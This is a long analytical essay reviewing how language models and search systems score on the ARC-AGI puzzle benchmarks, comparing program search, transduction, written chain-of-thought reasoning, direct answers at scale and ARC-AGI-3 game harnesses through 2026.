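Picking one program out of 8,000 contributes little information, equivalent to answering about 13 yes-or-no questions, because 2^13 is 8,192. A set of 8,000 random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have greatly narrowed the possibilities before the software checked any programs. It probably did this by using the demonstrations in its prompt to work out roughly what the rule was, since icecuber's search suggests that generic grid programs, written without regard to the puzzle, would not reach 43% on the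 semi-private set.

In a passage that a commenter quotes under Greenblatt's post, Chollet argues that program search needs some intuition about where to look, because the number of possible programs grows very quickly as they get longer. A language model can supply that intuition, but it is inexact, so software has to check its suggestions. He calls this combination of neural network and explicit program "neurosymbolic". One commenter replied that the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods is then nearly empty, since every human programmer also does better with a Python interpreter. Another answered that the claim could still be proved wrong if a language model, given the puzzles as prompts, returned the right grids by itself.

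The rise from 5% to 43% doesn't show how much search alone contributed. Some of the 8,000 programs were needed to make up for GPT-4o's errors in reading grids and writing code, not to find the rule. GPT-4o often misread the colours in pictures of grids, failing completely when the grids were larger than 12 by 12, and its programs were frequently off by one row or column. It also reasoned in writing before it wrote each program, and Greenblatt has no figures for what happens without that reasoning.

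### Programs and direct answers solve different puzzles

Li, Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison between finding a rule and predicting the grid. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B for induction, which means writing a program that turns the demonstration inputs into their outputs and then running it on the test input. They trained another copy for transduction, which means predicting the test output directly. In this comparison, they trained both copies on the same artificial puzzles and did not update the weights on the test puzzles.

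After training on 100,000 puzzles, the induction model solved 18.8% of the public evaluation puzzles and the transduction model solved 15.3%. A system that tried induction first, and used transduction only when no program fitted the demonstrations, solved 26.5%, because each method solved puzzles that the other missed. When the researchers retrained both models several times from different random starting points, each method kept solving much the same puzzles, so luck in training doesn't explain the difference.

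Induction was better at counting, exact calculation and rules that combine several concepts, while transduction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Induction's advantage at combining concepts supports part of Chollet's argument, because in induction the steps are written out as a program. But transduction solved many puzzles that induction could not, so a program isn't always the best way to represent a rule.

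Checking programs against the demonstrations is also imperfect, because about 9% of the programs that fitted every demonstration gave the wrong test output. In about half of the puzzles where this happened, most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote among them would give the correct output.

Induction depends heavily on how many programs it tries. With 20,000 programs per puzzle and more training data, it solved 38% of the public puzzles. A version small enough for the 2024 contest tried fewer than 400 programs per puzzle and solved 14% of the public puzzles. On the private puzzles, induction solved 4% and transduction solved 18%. The full system, which also used test-time training, solved 56.75% of the public puzzles, close to the human average.

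Program search can also work without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which evolves programs by repeatedly altering the better ones. It favours programs that describe the demonstrations briefly, much as CompressARC favours short descriptions, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide which changes it tries. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. This is a respectable score because ARC-AGI-2's designers had removed the puzzles that earlier brute-force programs could solve.

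AlexNot is a useful baseline because all of its task knowledge comes from its human authors and its search. If a system that combines a network with a search scores about 13% on these puzzles, that score alone doesn't show that the network contributed anything. But the networks in the 2025 contest did contribute something different. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, that year's winner, and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03%, but on the final private set, so the comparison is only approximate.

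### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's o-series models came closer to the commenter's test, because they received the puzzles as text and returned grids. OpenAI trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out attempts at problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) gives a list by Mike Knoop of how the scores rose over 2024, from 5% for GPT-4o to 32% for o1 on a high setting and about 50% for o1 Pro. In December, a preview of o3 did much better. ARC Prize tested the version that OpenAI went on to release in April 2025, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports:

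| Model | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | not tested |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | not tested |
| Released o3, low reasoning effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning effort | 53% | 2.9% |

The preview used 172 times as much computation for the higher score as for the lower one. ARC Prize later estimated that the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. The foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

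The main objection to the preview's scores is that OpenAI had trained it on about 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. OpenAI's staff played this down. *o3 oh my*, a collection of reactions to the announcement, quotes Rythm Garg of OpenAI as saying that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the team hadn't been thinking about ARC. Another employee, Brandon McKinzie, said he wrote a simple prompt and used it without further work. The 2024 contest entries were trained on far more ARC-like material, often hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, and still scored lower.

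The released model is better evidence on this point. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not directly trained this model on ARC, although the model's training data probably included some of the public puzzles, which are widely available online. The model still solved 53% of the hidden puzzles, about ten times GPT-4o's score, so training on ARC can't account for most of the improvement over GPT-4o.

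We can't tell why the released model did worse than the preview, because OpenAI had changed the model, adapted it for chat, given it less computation at test time and left out the direct training on ARC. On high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, since the answers it returned sooner were more often right.

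Its scores on ARC-AGI-2 were under 3%, although at least two members of the public had solved each puzzle. Being able to reason in writing therefore doesn't guarantee success when several new rules interact.

### Tree search or one long text?

In December 2024, Chollet guessed that o3 searches over programs written in ordinary language, using a second model to identify promising chains of thought and backtracking from bad ones. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which searches a tree of possible moves and uses a network to evaluate them.

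He saw two weaknesses in this kind of search compared with the program search he had been recommending. Software can run a Python program to check whether it reproduces the demonstrations, but a model has to judge a plan written in English, and it could judge wrongly on unfamiliar puzzles. He also thought o3 had needed chains of thought written or labelled by human experts, so it couldn't learn to search by itself the way AlphaZero learned to play.

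*o3 oh my* quotes a simpler description from OpenAI's Nat McAleese, who called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and attributed o3's strength to more of the same training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had similarly guessed that o1 and o3 might be "just the forward passes from one language model". Mitchell quotes him in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* but doesn't take a side, because OpenAI had revealed so little.

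The token counts that ARC Prize published favour the simpler account. In the smaller run, o3 scored 75.7% with about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. Only the larger run used tens of millions, which Chollet attributed to o3 having to explore an enormous number of paths. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample on the semi-private puzzles. By Mitchell's understanding, each sample was an independent attempt with the same prompt, and the most common answer was chosen, so the extra computation produced more votes rather than a deeper search. Multiplying the number of votes by 170 added 12 points, or fewer than two per doubling.

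This doesn't rule out a hidden tree search within each sample, but the published figures can be explained without one. A single text of 56,000 tokens has room for plenty of trial and error. In an example quoted by Chollet and colleagues, QwQ 32B, a smaller reasoning model, writes a question about whether each input row appears three times in the output, then one about how that fits with the rest, then "Wait", and returns to the third row. The model is searching over possible rules, using one network both to suggest them and to check them against the demonstrations.

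The two explanations are therefore similar, because in both the weights stay fixed and only the text and the activations that depend on it change during the puzzle. If Chollet is right about the separate judge, o3 resembles Greenblatt's system with a second network in place of the Python interpreter. If McAleese's description is complete, one frozen network both finds the rule and applies it, and only the vote happens outside the network.

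### Refinement loops

By late 2025, developers were again putting software around these models. Chollet and colleagues call the common pattern a refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to turn one candidate solution into a slightly better one. Greenblatt's revision step was an early example with a single round. Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training as a refinement loop, one that improves the network's weights.

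Versions that leave the weights frozen usually search over Python programs or English instructions. A system by Jeremy Berman evolves written instructions, and one by Eric Pang evolves Python programs and saves useful pieces in a library for later puzzles. Each system generates many candidates, tests them on the demonstrations, and includes the results in the next prompt, repeating this until a candidate reproduces every demonstration.

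The company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's reasoning model Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize confirmed that the loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle.

The model was the same with and without the loop, so the 23-point gain came from what happened at test time. Gemini 3 Pro therefore had not used all the knowledge in its weights when it answered without the loop. But the loop cost 38 times as much, and nobody reported what the model would have scored with the same money spent on independent attempts and a vote, so we can't say how much the feedback contributed beyond the extra computation.

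Chollet and colleagues add that a loop works only if the underlying model knows enough about the subject. They suspect that these models had learned about ARC itself. When reasoning about one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are ARC's colours for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model was familiar with the format of the hidden puzzles and probably with many similar rules, though it hadn't necessarily seen the puzzles themselves.

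### Do chains of thought recombine anything?

With written reasoning, a model might do better on ARC just by copying reasoning patterns from its training, without combining knowledge in new ways. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with language models they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which combinations the models had seen.

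Their tasks are small operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem names two operations to apply in turn, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final answer. When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, the models got 100% right. Here is what happened when it used a different pair:

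| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except "move, move" | Move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except "replace, replace" | Replace, replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only "replace, move" | Move, replace | 0% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could carry out the pair it knew and get the right answer with the wrong intermediate string. That row therefore doesn't count as a success. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought imitate the training data and become "a brittle mirage" outside it.

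The failures are real, but the training data made them likely. There are only four possible pairs of instructions, so if "move, move" is missing, every training problem that starts with a move continues with a replacement. A model can solve all of those problems without using the second instruction. Such a model would write the first step of "move, move" correctly and then do a replacement, which fits the result in the table. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks had the same problem with "jump". When about 0.015% of the extra training data came from the missing pair, the models quickly learned to handle it.

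Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable. It has the form

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a completely new task Δ is 1, so the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest error that can occur. The theorem then permits any result at all, including perfect accuracy.

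In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes three other objections. First, the tasks involve following fixed instructions, so the model never has to choose between approaches or go back and try another, which is most of what reasoning models do. Second, the model was tiny, with about 600,000 weights. Third, the paper doesn't compare the model with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields. The current version of the paper largely answers the second objection, because it reports similar trends in models of up to three billion weights trained from scratch, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after further training on the task. The first objection is stronger, because a solver has to discover an ARC rule, whereas these prompts name the operations. The experiment therefore leaves out the part of ARC where trial and error would help most.

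### When composing works

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, got the opposite result. They consider models trained on single steps but not on the complete task. For example, a model that has learned to translate English to French and French to German can translate English to German by writing the French first, even if it has never seen an English sentence paired with a German one.

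Their theorem says that errors can add up along the chain but can't grow faster than that:

R ≤ (B·k / log 2) · Σᵢ Rᵢ

Here R is the expected loss on the whole task, Rᵢ is the loss on step i, k is the number of tokens per step, and B is again the largest possible loss. The multiplier doesn't depend on the number of steps. For example, if a model gets each step wrong one time in 1,000, a chain of 20 steps will go wrong at most 2% of the time. In experiments with sequences of symbolic operations, models that wrote out their steps could handle longer and unfamiliar combinations, while models trained to answer directly could not.

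The theorem assumes that each step looks like a step from training, which probably explains the conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results. After the first move in "move, move", their model had to continue from a prompt that had not appeared at that stage in training, so the second step was out of distribution. Liang and colleagues' models did best when the text explicitly recorded the current state, so that the next step depended only on familiar information. Another version of the theorem adds a penalty for each step that doesn't match those in training.

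So chains of thought can recombine knowledge, at least when the pieces are familiar and the text keeps them separate. This doesn't explain how a model finds the right steps, because both the theorem and Zhao and colleagues' prompts presuppose those steps.

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to find them, but the results are mixed:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both.
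- In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had seen only single operations scored 0% on their combination, and reinforcement learning on the combination didn't help.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.
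- In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with four billion weights, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined which combinations of skills transfer. Models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic, and each solution's structure was defined by which calculations feed into which. After reinforcement learning, the models could produce structures absent from training but remained unreliable on some lopsided ones. This suggests the models had learned to reuse parts of solutions, not just to write longer ones.

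Reinforcement learning seems to extend a model's ability to combine skills much more easily than it creates that ability. Similarly, in the function-fitting experiments, a network needed training on one sum of waves before it could fit others. Large language models are trained on many texts in which people combine skills, so o3 probably had a good deal of this ability before reinforcement learning. This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

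### What is left of the three readings

The strong reading is false, because o3 solved most of ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles with frozen weights and without running programs on them. Greenblatt's earlier results were not quite enough to refute it, since a defender could credit the Python interpreter. The only defense left is that the rules were already familiar, which is hard to maintain for the released o3. It scored 53% without direct training on ARC, while GPT-4o had scored 5% despite having had access to the same public puzzles. Chollet no longer holds the strong reading. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and could adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know.

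A system can solve a puzzle without finding the abstraction its designer had in mind. Mitchell describes a network that learned to play the video game Breakout very well but did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Beger and colleagues found a milder problem in o3, which sometimes reached a correct ConceptARC grid by an unintended or wrong rule. This limits how well we should expect its solutions to carry over to other settings, but it isn't enough to support the strong reading, since most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule.

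The weaker claim still holds. Models at the scale of 2020 to 2024 failed when they answered directly, although GPT-4o scored low partly because it didn't use knowledge it already had.

The middle reading, that a frozen network can solve new tasks only by searching or reasoning at test time, fits all of these results very well. Scores rose without any change to the weights when systems wrote programs, wrote longer chains of thought or revised their answers. This is evidence that search and reasoning are enough for many puzzles, but not that they are necessary, because a more capable network might do the same work in fewer written steps or none. Chollet and colleagues mention one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle on which Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro solved it with 96, which is hardly enough text to do more than state a rule.

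## How far does scaling take models that answer without written reasoning?

Chollet's argument was originally about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. If static inference only retrieves what the model stored during pretraining, a far bigger model should answer many more exam questions correctly but still do badly on ARC. o3 and its successors can't be used to test this prediction, because OpenAI changed both the training and the way the models answer.

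### From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5

Chollet estimates that language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and early 2025, while their ARC scores stayed close to zero. His main example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which answered without a reasoning stage. The Decoder reports that it scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet had made the same point in December 2024 about the slow rise in scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024).

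The 50,000-fold figure is harder to check than the scores, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size. Chollet presumably starts counting from a much smaller model of 2019, such as GPT-2, because training computation can't have grown that much since GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10^23 operations. Fifty thousand times that is about 1.6 × 10^28, far beyond any plausible figure for a model of early 2025. GPT-3 also scored 0%, so the rise to 10% came with much less than 50,000-fold growth.

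GPT-4.5's contemporaries scored no higher. In mid-2025, ARC Prize listed xAI's Grok 3 at 5.5%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 4.4% and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-Nano at 0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored higher in 2024, at 14%. With only 100 hidden puzzles, the order of these models means little, but all of them scored far below the average person, so Chollet's description of the scores is fair.

The zeros on ARC-AGI-2 are weaker evidence than they seem. o3 wrote long chains of thought and still scored under 3%, so in 2025 the benchmark was too hard to show a difference between models that answer directly and models that reason in writing.

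### Reading a curve near the bottom

Taken at face value, a ten-point gain from a 50,000-fold increase in scale is about two points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a model would need more than 20 further tenfold increases to reach 60%, roughly the human average on the public puzzles.

Two scores don't determine the shape of a curve, however. If each tenfold increase instead doubled the odds of solving a puzzle, the score would also rise from below 1% to 10% over a 50,000-fold increase. Four more tenfold increases beyond GPT-4.5 would then bring it to 64%, compared with about 19% on the straight line.

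ARC's all-or-nothing scoring makes the steeper curve more plausible than it may sound. If errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy on each cell from 97.7% to 99.5% raises its success rate on 10-by-10 grids from 10% to 61%. Steady gains in per-cell accuracy could therefore look like years of failure followed by sudden success. This is a reason to doubt that direct answers must fail "at any scale", but it isn't evidence that a larger model would succeed, because a model that has the wrong rule won't solve the task by writing each cell more accurately.

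Spending money at test time has raised accuracy much more. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches to ARC and found that accuracy rose by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in cost per puzzle. This estimate is very rough, because they had costs for only ten of the systems they plotted, and those systems differed in much besides cost. They also note that larger models score higher within each version of ARC, but they can't tell whether this reflects better reasoning or training data that resembled the puzzles.

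### Direct answers beside written reasoning

The table compares direct-answer scores from 2020 to 2025 with scores for models that reasoned in writing. The 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*. Costs are per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

| Model | Date | Written reasoning | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None | 0% | — | — |
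| GPT-4o | 2024 | None | 5% | — | — |
| GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | None | About 10% | 0% | — |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Mid-2025 | None | 4.4% | 0% | $0.008 |
| Grok 3 | Mid-2025 | None | 5.5% | — | $0.009 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Mid-2025 | Low | 16.5% | — | $0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Mid-2025 | Yes | 15.8% | — | $0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mid-2025 | Up to 16,000 tokens | 40% | — | $0.37 |
| o3 | Mid-2025 | High | 60.8% | — | $0.50 |
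| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | Low | 84% | 46% | — |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | Max | 89% | 61.4% | $0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | High | 97.5% | 88.3% | — |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Best setting | 98.5% | 95.8% | — |

The most useful comparison is between Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini. Mini is much smaller, but it wrote out some reasoning and scored three times as high for almost the same price. The two models also had different training, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole difference in score.

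Written reasoning didn't guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length and scored 15.8%, hardly more than the 14% Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored by answering directly. A year later, another DeepSeek model solved 89% of the puzzles for two cents each. Both DeepSeek models reasoned in writing, so most of the difference between them must come from better training, a better base model or more suitable data.

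DeepSeek V4 Flash is the only model in the table with two settings, and it reasoned in both. Going from low to maximum effort added 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-2. The larger gain on ARC-AGI-2 fits the fact that its puzzles take more steps, 2.7 on average compared with 1.3 for ARC-AGI-1, by Vahdati and colleagues' count. Extending the trend to no reasoning at all would be a guess, because even low effort lets the model try out a rule. Single runs also involve some luck. The model solved at least three public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at high effort that it missed at maximum effort.

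### What does "off" switch off?

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines a "base LLM" result as single-shot inference from a general-purpose language model without extended reasoning. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 clearly fit this definition. Later models are harder to classify because the same model can reason or not depending on a setting. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* has a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, which lists GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking set to "none". It also lists two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but their settings start at "low". In July, ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 only on high and maximum effort. The strongest models have therefore been tested much less without reasoning than with it.

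Setting a model's reasoning effort to "none" removes the separate reasoning stage, but the model can still write steps in its answer unless the prompt or the software prevents it. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with software that let the model carry notes from one move to the next. It scored 35.2% with reasoning effort at "none" and 17.5% at "low".

A model that answers an ARC task with only a grid still typically uses more than one forward pass. It writes the grid cell by cell, with a new pass for each cell, and every pass can read the cells before it. In the toy puzzle, the first cell of the answer is black if the grid is mirrored and green if it isn't, so the model has to decide whether to mirror the grid before it writes anything. The first red cell is the sixth, so the model doesn't have to apply the colour rule until the sixth pass. However, the early cells rarely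 record anything like a plan.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger complication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Switching off its reasoning at test time doesn't undo that training. A network that has practised writing out solutions may have learned to do some of the steps internally. A high score with reasoning off would therefore count against the middle reading, but it wouldn't show that the improvement came from a larger pretraining run.

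Training data also matters, and for direct answers on ARC, suitable training has helped more than size alone. After training on artificial puzzles, Li, Hu and colleagues' small Llama model scored 29.1% on the public puzzles, nearly three times GPT-4.5's score on the hidden ones. The two sets probably differ in difficulty, but not by enough to explain a gap that large.

### How much can a model work out without writing?

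Mathematics problems are a cleaner test of unwritten reasoning because the answer can be a single number. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer easy mathematics problems immediately, with no working. Greenblatt then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for a problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving. No people were timed. Instead, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American school competition. These estimates could be systematically too long or too short, so the models' accuracy is firmer evidence than their time horizons.

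*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a related experiment by Greenblatt. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems without written reasoning. When Greenblatt put meaningless text, such as "Filler: 1 2 3", between the problem and the answer, accuracy rose to 51%, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a million tries. Repeating the problem also helped. Earlier studies had found that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

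Greenblatt supplied the filler, so Opus 4.5 couldn't use it to write down intermediate results. The filler gave the model more tokens to compute on in parallel, but no extra layers for steps that depend on one another.

These problems are of a familiar kind, so solving them doesn't require discovering a new rule. The results are still relevant to ARC because they show that the amount of work a frozen network does before its first written word grew between model generations, and that in recent models it grows with a longer prompt. GPT-4's failure at direct answers is therefore not enough to show that later networks must fail too.

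Other evidence suggests that models don't normally plan far ahead. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal activations, to test how much of a chain of thought a language model has planned before writing it. They found that the models planned only a short way ahead and worked step by step, without a precise overall plan. This fits the middle reading quite well. But a model that can write out its reasoning has little need to plan internally, so the result shows what models usually do rather than the most they could do. Greenblatt's tests are a better guide to that limit because the models had to answer without written reasoning.

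### The weak reading or the middle one?

The scores fit the weak reading, that models answering directly failed at the scale of 2020 to 2024, and GPT-4.5's result extends the pattern into 2025. Chollet's narrower claim about pretraining also holds over the range developers have tested.

The middle reading says that a frozen network can solve new tasks only by searching or reasoning at test time. These scores don't support the word "only". The Llama model and some of the small transformers trained to combine functions or invented words look like exceptions. A defender of the middle reading could discount Llama because it used beam search and its artificial puzzles may have made many of the rules familiar. The weak reading currently fits the data better because it needs no such exceptions.

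Vahdati and colleagues report that systems without test-time adaptation level off at 30% to 40% on ARC-AGI-1. That range is far above GPT-4.5's score, so it can't describe general-purpose models that answer directly, and it doesn't establish the ceiling that the middle reading depends on. Their figures for direct prediction also include the Hierarchical Reasoning Model at 40.3%, although that network trains on the test puzzles' demonstrations.

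### What a clean test would need

Commercial models' scores don't show how far scaling can take a model without written reasoning, even when the models come in several sizes. In September and October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in order from the cheapest line to the most expensive, scored 61.3%, 83.9% and 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2. All three could reason in writing, and Anthropic hasn't published how big they are or how their training differed, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from size. Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 36.5% in July, and Inkling Small scored 40.1% two weeks later, so a change in training can evidently outweigh a change in size.

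A proper test would train models of perhaps five sizes with the same recipe, each using ten times the computation of the one before. The models would get no training after pretraining, since reinforcement learning would bring back the problem of practised reasoning. Researchers would have to remove ARC puzzles, artificial imitations and discussions of their solutions from the training text. They would also need hidden puzzles written after the text was collected, because no filter catches everything. Software would force each model to begin its answer with the first cell of the grid, and would accept only one answer, with no voting.

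A thousand puzzles would cut the standard error at 10% from three points to one. The researchers should also record the probability that each model gives to the correct grid:

log P(grid) = Σᵢ log P(cellᵢ | prompt, earlier correct cells)

This measure can show progress even in a model that never gets a whole grid right. For the 12-cell toy answer, a model that gives ten colours equal probability needs about 40 bits to specify the grid, while one that predicts each correct colour with near certainty needs almost none. The measure slightly overstates the model's ability, because the earlier correct cells reveal part of the rule, so it should accompany the ordinary score.

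Larger models may also just read grids better. To control for that, the test needs a second set of puzzles with the same grid sizes but rules that appeared often in training. If scores rise with model size on the familiar rules but stay flat on new combinations of the same operations, that would strongly support the middle interpretation. If both rise, the models that answered directly from 2020 to 2024 failed at least partly because they were too small.

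## Did the systems of 2026 adapt to new tasks, or had they been prepared for them?

Systems that reason or search at test time now solve nearly all of ARC's grid puzzles. They may be working out new rules, or their developers may have trained them on so many similar puzzles that few rules are new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is better than earlier versions for telling which is true, because its designers made the hidden games unlike the public ones and a player has to learn each game by playing it.

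### How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, but only with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize reports scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every model and lets the model carry notes forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer.

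The Claude Opus 5 score below comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December scores come from Faisal.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
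| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | December | 81.2% | — |

To score 100%, a model has to finish every level in about as few moves as the human baseline, which is the median among the people who finished that level. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%.

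A system can get a low score without understanding much. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions change the screen, and relied on chance to find a winning combination. So GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is weak evidence that it had worked out any rules, but nobody has come near the later scores by exploring blindly.

### What a model remembers between moves

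In the Standard harness, a short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. Any private reasoning before the reply is lost after each move, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model still has its past moves and notes, but once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. Each screen has 64 × 64 cells and takes up at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 screens fit, while people need about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game.

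In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. Its staff read the model's attempts and found that it was working out the game afresh at every move. They then turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, compaction, summarises old parts of the conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives only the settings' combined effect, so we can't tell which mattered more.

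The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because Sol's score is for the public games, which are easier than the semi-private games used for official scores.

Chollet responds in the same article that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. Companies will then use different settings, which he considers tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

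This dispute matters for adaptation because a frozen model keeps what it learns about a game only in its text, so deleting the text deletes the learning. A low score after such deletion could mean either that the model never worked out the rules or that it worked them out and then lost them. The people who set the baseline remembered their earlier thoughts, so the Provider Adapter scores are fairer to compare with theirs. The Standard harness also requires the model to decide for itself what is worth writing down, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do.

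Other harnesses supply much more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, which has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. But whenever a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with the stronger model and kept the better result, whereas people got one attempt per game. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system, AVO, raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

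Before the launch, ARC Prize had tested how well such help carries over to other games. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that a hand-built harness does not make a model generally better at new games. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screens well enough to play at least one game, so misreading can't explain all the early failures.

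### What went wrong in the early runs

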